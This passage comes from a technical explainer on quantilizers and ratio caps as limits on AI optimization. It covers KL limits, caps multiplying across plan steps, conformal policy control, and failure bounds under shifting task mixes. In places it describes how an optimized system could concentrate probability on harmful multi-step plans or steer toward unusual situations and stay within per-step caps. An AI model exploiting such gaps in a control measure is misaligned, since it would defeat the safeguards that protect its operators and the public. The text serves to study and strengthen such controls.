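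A silent teacher is a mild failure, and Cohen and colleagues say the experiment confirms only parts of the theory. But limits of this size would not protect against the harm in the running case. Even at the median harm rate, a limit of 10 nats allows a 66% chance of harm, and any limit above 16.1 nats allows harm with certainty.

The operator needs to know the imitator's harm rate, including in unfamiliar situations, or use a more cautious imitator, whether the limit is on KL divergence or on the ratio. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and asks for help with whatever probability is left over. If the true model is among the plausible ones, these probabilities are never higher than the person's own, so a KL limit or ratio cap relative to this imitator also holds relative to the person. Nobody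 yet knows a practical way to build this imitator.

### Caps multiply over the steps of a plan

Suppose a crash happens only if a trader makes ten particular choices in a row, each of which human traders make one time in five. The probability of a crash is then 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. A system with a ratio cap of 2 at each step can make each choice with probability 0.4, which raises the probability of a crash to 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. With a cap of 5 at each step, the system can make the crash certain, even though each choice would look ordinary.

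Capping the ratio at c for each of k steps allows a ratio of up to c^k for the whole plan. The world's responses don't change this, because their probabilities are the same whichever system is acting, so they cancel out of the ratio. Keeping the ratio for a 100-step plan below 88 requires an equal cap of at most about 1.046, or 0.065 bits, at each step.

The operator can instead apply the cap to the whole plan. For example, drawing 88 complete plans from the reference distribution and choosing the best keeps the ratio below 88, regardless of the plans' length. If the system must respond to events as they happen, it can keep a running product of the ratios for the actions it has taken. The permitted ratio at each step is 88 divided by that product, so once the product reaches 88, the system can only imitate the reference distribution. This lets it select more strongly at the steps where a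 good choice matters most.

KL divergences add over the steps instead of multiplying. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total rather than the average per token. In their experiment, lengthening the conversation while keeping the total at 20 nats made silence more frequent, even though the average divergence per token fell. In the running case, 0.0035 nats spread over a 256-token answer is about 14 millionths of a nat per token.

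Separate limits on each step are enough if one step can cause the harm by itself and the operator can bound the harm rate in every situation the system might reach. The probabilities then add, so with ten steps, a cap of 2 and a harm rate of at most 1 in 20,000 per step, the total probability of harm is at most 10 × 2 × 1/20,000, or 1 in 1,000. An average harm rate over the situations people usually reach isn't enough, because the system may steer toward unusual ones.

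The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has studied a less restrictive approach for tasks that move among a finite set of states. If the hidden cost depends only on the state, the operator can cap how often the system visits each state, compared with the reference policy, instead of capping the ratio for every possible history. Several routes can lead to the same state, so a large increase in the use of one route matters less if the others become rarer.

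*Computing an exact quantilal policy* shows how to find the best policy of this kind by linear programming, a method for optimizing under linear constraints. The unknowns are the frequencies of each state and action. The program maximizes expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the largest visit ratio, and rules out states that the reference policy never reaches. The frequencies must also be consistent with how actions lead from one state to the next.

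Kosoy's method requires the operator to know those transition probabilities, and the states must record everything relevant to the harm. In the trading example, recording only the latest choice would miss the danger, so the state would also need to count how many of the ten choices had already occurred. The method also discounts the future, so it gives less weight to a crash late in the plan than to an early one.

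### From a lifetime tolerance to a tolerance per task

An operator often starts with a tolerance for the whole period of use. If T is the largest acceptable probability of any harm over N tasks, then this tolerance per task is always sufficient:

t = T/N

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related. For N tasks, the ratio cap therefore becomes T/(N × u), so each doubling of N lowers the limit on selection by one bit.

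The running tolerance of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a lifetime tolerance of 10% over 100 tasks. With the same lifetime tolerance and 1,000 tasks, the cap falls from 88 to 8.8. Beyond about 8,800 tasks, it falls below 1, and even imitation is too risky. Safety standards for widely used systems look so extreme because risk accumulates with use. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides on assuring critical systems, cites civil aviation's requirement of at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. A fleet that flies 10 million hours would still have up to a 1% chance of such a failure.

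The formula covers only harms that arise within a single task. If many separate sales together cause a crash, the tasks are steps in one long plan, and their caps multiply. A reader's comment on *explained simply quantilizers* makes this point about daily stock trading, where correlations between days can make the overall guarantee much weaker than the guarantee for each day.

### One unknown harm rate for every task

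Dividing the lifetime tolerance by N can be stricter than necessary, because every task has the same unknown harm rate. Suppose the operator uses a cap of 88 and includes a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. If all harmful actions survive selection, the results are:

| Tasks | Expected number of harms | Chance of any harm if each task had its own independent rate | Chance of any harm with one shared rate |
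|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 6.9% |

The expected number of harms is the same in both cases, but a shared rate concentrates them in the few scenarios where the rate is high. If the model is wrong, 100 tasks cause about nine harms on average, whereas they almost certainly cause none if the median estimate is right.

*Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) studies this effect. An assessor who treats the mean failure rate as the true rate will underestimate the chance that a system survives a long period without failing. More uncertainty can even make survival more likely if the mean stays fixed. This is not a reason to welcome uncertainty in the running case, because there the median is fixed and a wider spread raises the mean.

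The total number of harms is hard to predict even over many tasks, because the tasks share one uncertain harm rate. Over 10,000 tasks, the expected number of harms is 10. If each task had its own independent rate, the total would usually be between 4 and 17. With one shared rate, the expected total is about 0.09 if the median is right and 880 if the model is wrong. The same is true when a hundred companies use one AI model, because their harm rates are all high or all low. An insurer that covered all of them would reduce its risk by almost nothing by spreading it across them.

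The operator therefore learns a great deal about the rate from the first harm. If it occurs on the first task, the probability that the model is wrong rises from 1% to 88%, and the chance of harm on the next task rises from 0.1% to about 8%. An operator who stops the system immediately after the first harm expects at most 0.02 harms over 100 planned tasks, instead of 0.1. In that case the operator can reasonably set the cap using the chance of any harm, although the result depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its mean.

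Stopping doesn't help if the first harm is irreversible, or if nobody notices it for months. It also does little when many copies run at the same time. If the model is wrong and 1,000 copies each carry out one task, they cause about 88 harms on average before anyone can react.

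## Calibrating the limit directly from reference data

All the limits so far start from a figure for the harm rate p, and any figure tighter than the 3/n bound needs some prior belief about p. *Conformal* methods in statistics need neither. They use past cases with known outcomes to adjust a setting, such as a threshold, until they can guarantee an average error rate on the next case. Prinster and colleagues apply this idea to the ratio cap. Their method, conformal policy control, uses labeled reference data to set a limit on the optimized system without a distribution over p.

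### How the method sets the cap

The operator needs a reference distribution believed to be safe, an optimized system that nobody has yet tested, and a tolerance t. As before, R(a) is the reference probability of an action. Write O(a) for its probability under the optimized system before any limit. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw n actions from the reference distribution and label each one 1 if it causes the harm and 0 if it does not.
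2. Choose a low trial value for the clip level, β. Wherever the optimized system makes an action more than β times as likely as the reference distribution does, cut its probability back to β × R(a). Then divide by the new total, ψ, so that the probabilities add up to one: S(a) = min(O(a), β × R(a)) / ψ.
3. Give each labeled action the weight w = S(a)/R(a). An action that the clipped system would take 20 times as often counts 20 times.
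4. Add one imaginary case for the next task, with the largest weight any action could have, and assume that it causes the harm.
5. Calculate the weighted share of harmful cases, including the imaginary one. If it is within the tolerance, raise β and repeat. Stop at the first β that fails and keep the last one that passed.
6. To run the clipped system, draw an action from the reference distribution and accept it with probability O(a)/(β × R(a)), or with certainty if that ratio is above one. After a rejection, draw again.

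The test in step 5 is:

(sum of the weights of harmful cases + w_max) / (sum of all weights + w_max) ≤ t

The ratio cap c is β/ψ rather than the clip level β, because rescaling raises every probability again after clipping. When β is very low, the clipped system is identical to the reference distribution and c is 1. The sampling in step 6 takes c draws on average for each accepted action, so a cap of 88 takes about as much compute as best-of-88. If β is high, it can take less compute to draw from the optimized system and reject some of the actions to which it gives too much probability.

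Suppose an operator has 100,000 plans by human traders, none of which caused a crash, and a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. The plans' weights add up to about 100,000. At a cap of 50, the imaginary crash gets a weight of 50, which is 50/100,050 of the total, or about 0.5 in 1,000, so the cap passes. The highest whole-number cap that passes is 100. Without the imaginary crash, any cap would pass, because the data contain no crashes.

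If one of the plans caused a crash, the permitted cap depends on whether the optimized system favors that plan. If the system favors it up to the cap, there are now two harmful cases with the largest weight, and the permitted cap falls to 50. If the system would almost never choose it, the plan's weight is close to zero and the cap stays near 100. The bound of c times p does not distinguish these cases, because it assumes that selection filters out none of the harmful actions.

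The search runs upward from the safe end because raising the cap doesn't necessarily increase harm. Under a moderate cap, the AI might favor harmful plans that it would pass over for better ones under a higher cap, so a high cap can look safe when a lower one doesn't. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method that works only when a more cautious setting can never increase the loss. It shows that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues drop the condition, but this adds an extra term to their guarantee.

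### The guarantee

For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the theorem is:

average probability of harm ≤ t + max(t, 1 − t) × ε

Here ε measures how stable the calibration is, as the average relative change in β when one record in the data replaces another. The theorem takes ε as given, and how much ε matters depends on the tolerance. If ε is 0.01, a tolerance of 0.2 becomes 0.208, which is a negligible change, but a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 becomes 11 in 1,000.

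The theorem also assumes that the reference distribution meets the tolerance, that the mix of tasks stays the same, and that the operator can calculate the probability of any action under both systems. Any action that one system might take must have nonzero probability under the others. Clipping partly enforces this, since an action with zero reference probability also has zero probability in the clipped system.

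The operator can add results from the clipped system to the data and recalibrate, but computing the exact weights then requires summing over every order in which the records could have arisen. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all the records as draws from one mixture of the past systems. They also estimate the largest weight from a sample, which could miss the highest ratio. The theorem covers only the exact weights. An operator who uses only reference data avoids both approximations, because the weight is then S(a)/R(a) and cannot exceed β/ψ.

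### Experiments at high tolerances

Prinster and colleagues tested the ratio cap on *active learning*, in which a program chooses which records to learn from next. They used data on robot arms, airfoil noise, and medical spending. They marked records with unusual combinations of features as likely to be infeasible, meaning that choosing one counts as a violation. The optimized system looked for the records it was most uncertain about, which tended to be the infeasible ones. Each run started with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration. With a tolerance of 0.2, the method kept violations at the target level while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any limit.

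The sequence-design experiment was harder. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, which were scored by an artificial function that imitates protein-design problems. After each round, the model was trained further on the results. Without the cap, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. The cap kept that share under control, and tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better final sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In a further test on a two-dimensional optimization problem with a tolerance of 0.4, the capped system stayed well below the target, while a standard method exceeded it at all three settings tried.

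In the experiment with the strictest reported targets, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and a filter removed claims below a confidence threshold. Prinster and colleagues calibrated that threshold with a related method instead of a ratio cap, using 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%. The share of false claims among those left stayed at or below the target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.

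These are good results for frequent, minor failures, but 0.2 and 0.6 are 200 and 600 times the tolerance in the running case. At such levels, even a small calibration set is likely to contain failures and can be used to identify which actions to avoid, whereas a record of a rare and severe harm will usually contain no failures.

### What the method implies for rare harms

If all n reference draws are clean, the only harmful case is the imaginary one. Its weight is c if the optimized system pushes some actions up to the cap. The weights of the real cases average one, because the probabilities of the clipped system add up to one, so their sum is about n. The test becomes:

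c / (n + c) ≤ t, and therefore c ≤ n × t / (1 − t) ≈ n × t

The approximation is good because the sum of the weights typically varies by at most about 3% by chance when the tolerance t is 1 in 1,000. At that tolerance, the operator needs 999 clean draws before the test permits even a cap of 1. The cap of 88 from the running case requires about 88,000 clean draws, and a cap of 10,000 requires ten million.

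The 3/n bound permits a cap of only n × t/3, a third as much. The difference arises because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. Suppose that the true harm rate is 3 in 100,000, that the operator labels 100,000 draws, and that the optimized system favors every harmful plan up to the cap. With k harms in the data, the permitted cap is about n × t/(k + 1), which gives these results:

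| Harms in the data | Chance of this result | Permitted cap | Probability of harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100 | 3.0 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 15% | 50 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 22% | 33 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 22% | 25 | 0.75 in 1,000 |
| 4 or more | 35% | 20 or less | 0.6 in 1,000 or less |

The average is 0.95 in 1,000, which is within the tolerance. In general, the average is t × (1 − exp(−n × p)), which never exceeds t, so the stability term isn't needed in this simplified case. Yet the operator has a one-in-five chance of ending up with a system that exceeds the tolerance, and the cap is highest when the data contain no harms. At other harm rates, the chance of exceeding the tolerance can approach one half, although the excess is then usually small.

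Angelopoulos and colleagues' results show the same variation in practice. They calibrated a program that marks polyps in medical images so that it would miss at most 10% of the polyp area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of test images. They note that a high-probability guarantee is attractive to someone who needs to stay below the limit rather than average close to it. An operator who will calibrate once and deploy once has that need, and should divide the conformal cap by three when the record is clean.

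The formula also shows how much the method really gains by leaving out the prior. A cap of n × t/(k + 1) is what an operator would get by using (k + 1)/n as the harm figure. That is almost exactly the mean rate after n draws with k harms if the operator starts from a uniform prior on p. Such a prior is extremely pessimistic about rare harms, so the operator has not escaped its consequences by declining to choose one. The last column here uses the mean rate from the lognormal prior in the running case, without any allowance for model error:

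| Clean draws | Conformal cap | Cap from the 3/n bound | Cap from the mean rate with the lognormal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 33 | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 330 | 6,300 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 3,300 | 28,000 |

At 100,000 draws, using the prior allows about 20 times more selection, or 4.4 extra bits. Giving up the prior makes sense only if its median of 1 in 10 million is little more than a guess.

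### Failure bounds when the conditions of use change

Software engineers faced a similar problem earlier, when testing nuclear protection systems. These systems must respond to many kinds of incident, so engineers test them on a mixture. They ran the Sizewell B system through 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claim that it would fail in at most one incident in 1,000. That claim assumes that real incidents occur in the same proportions as the simulated ones. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) worked out what failure bound such tests still support if the proportions differ.

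Suppose that N tests without a failure include n_i of type i, and that type i makes up a share f_i of cases in use. The tests rule out, with 95% confidence, any set of failure rates that would have produced more than three failures on average. The worst set that they leave open puts all the failures into the type with the fewest tests relative to its use. The 95% bound on the overall failure rate is therefore:

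3 × (largest value of f_i / n_i) = (3/N) × S

where S is the largest factor by which any type is more common in use than in the tests. This is the ratio cap again, applied to kinds of task instead of actions. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound is 3/n multiplied by the largest ratio, and the conformal method with a clean record amounts to 1/n multiplied by the largest ratio.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 clean tests cover five types of incident and support a bound of 1 in 1,000. Only six of the tests (0.2%) are of the rarest type. If that type rises to 10.2% of cases in use, 51 times its share of the tests, S is 51 and the bound rises to 51 in 1,000. An exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000, because the formula overestimates the bound when a type has very few tests. An older formula, which sums over the types instead of taking the worst one, gives a bound that is much too low here. They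 report it as 2.1 in 1,000, although the formula as they print it gives 6.

Adding 300 tests of the rarest type, which increases the total by only 10%, limits the worst-case bound to about 2.3 in 1,000 if the share of any one type rises by ten percentage points. Adding 300 tests of every type keeps the bound at 1 in 1,000.

Conformal policy control assumes that the mix of tasks never changes, but an AI operator can use this result to allow for changes. If some kind of task might become S times as common, that increase multiplies with the ratio cap, so the permitted cap falls from n × t to n × t/S. With 100,000 clean draws and a tenfold increase in the riskiest tasks, the cap falls from 100 to 10. Extra reference draws on the rare, risky tasks would recover most of the loss if the operator knows which tasks those are, but they don't help with a kind of task that nobody thought to include.

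### Errors that calibration does not correct

The guarantee covers harm as the labels record it. In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and labeled whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, so the result limits the share of claims that the model would label false. If a harm detector misses every harm, the cap keeps growing with the number of draws. A million draws with no detected harm would permit a cap of 1,000. If the true harm rate were 1 in 100,000, the system could then cause harm in 1 task out of 100.

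The method also can't make an unsafe reference distribution safe. When the data support no cap, it falls back on imitating the reference distribution, and the theorem assumes that this is acceptable. Prinster and colleagues note that any baseline will do if the operator accepts its risk. That is reasonable for a tolerance of 0.2, which ten clean records can support. But at a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, an operator with fewer than 999 records can't confirm the assumption from the data and is relying on the same kind of prior judgment that the method was supposed to replace.

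The operator therefore still needs an allowance for model errors that don't show up in the data, and can add it to the conformal harm figure of 1/n. With an allowance of 2 in a million, a million clean draws permit a cap of about 330 instead of 1,000, and further draws can never raise it above 500.
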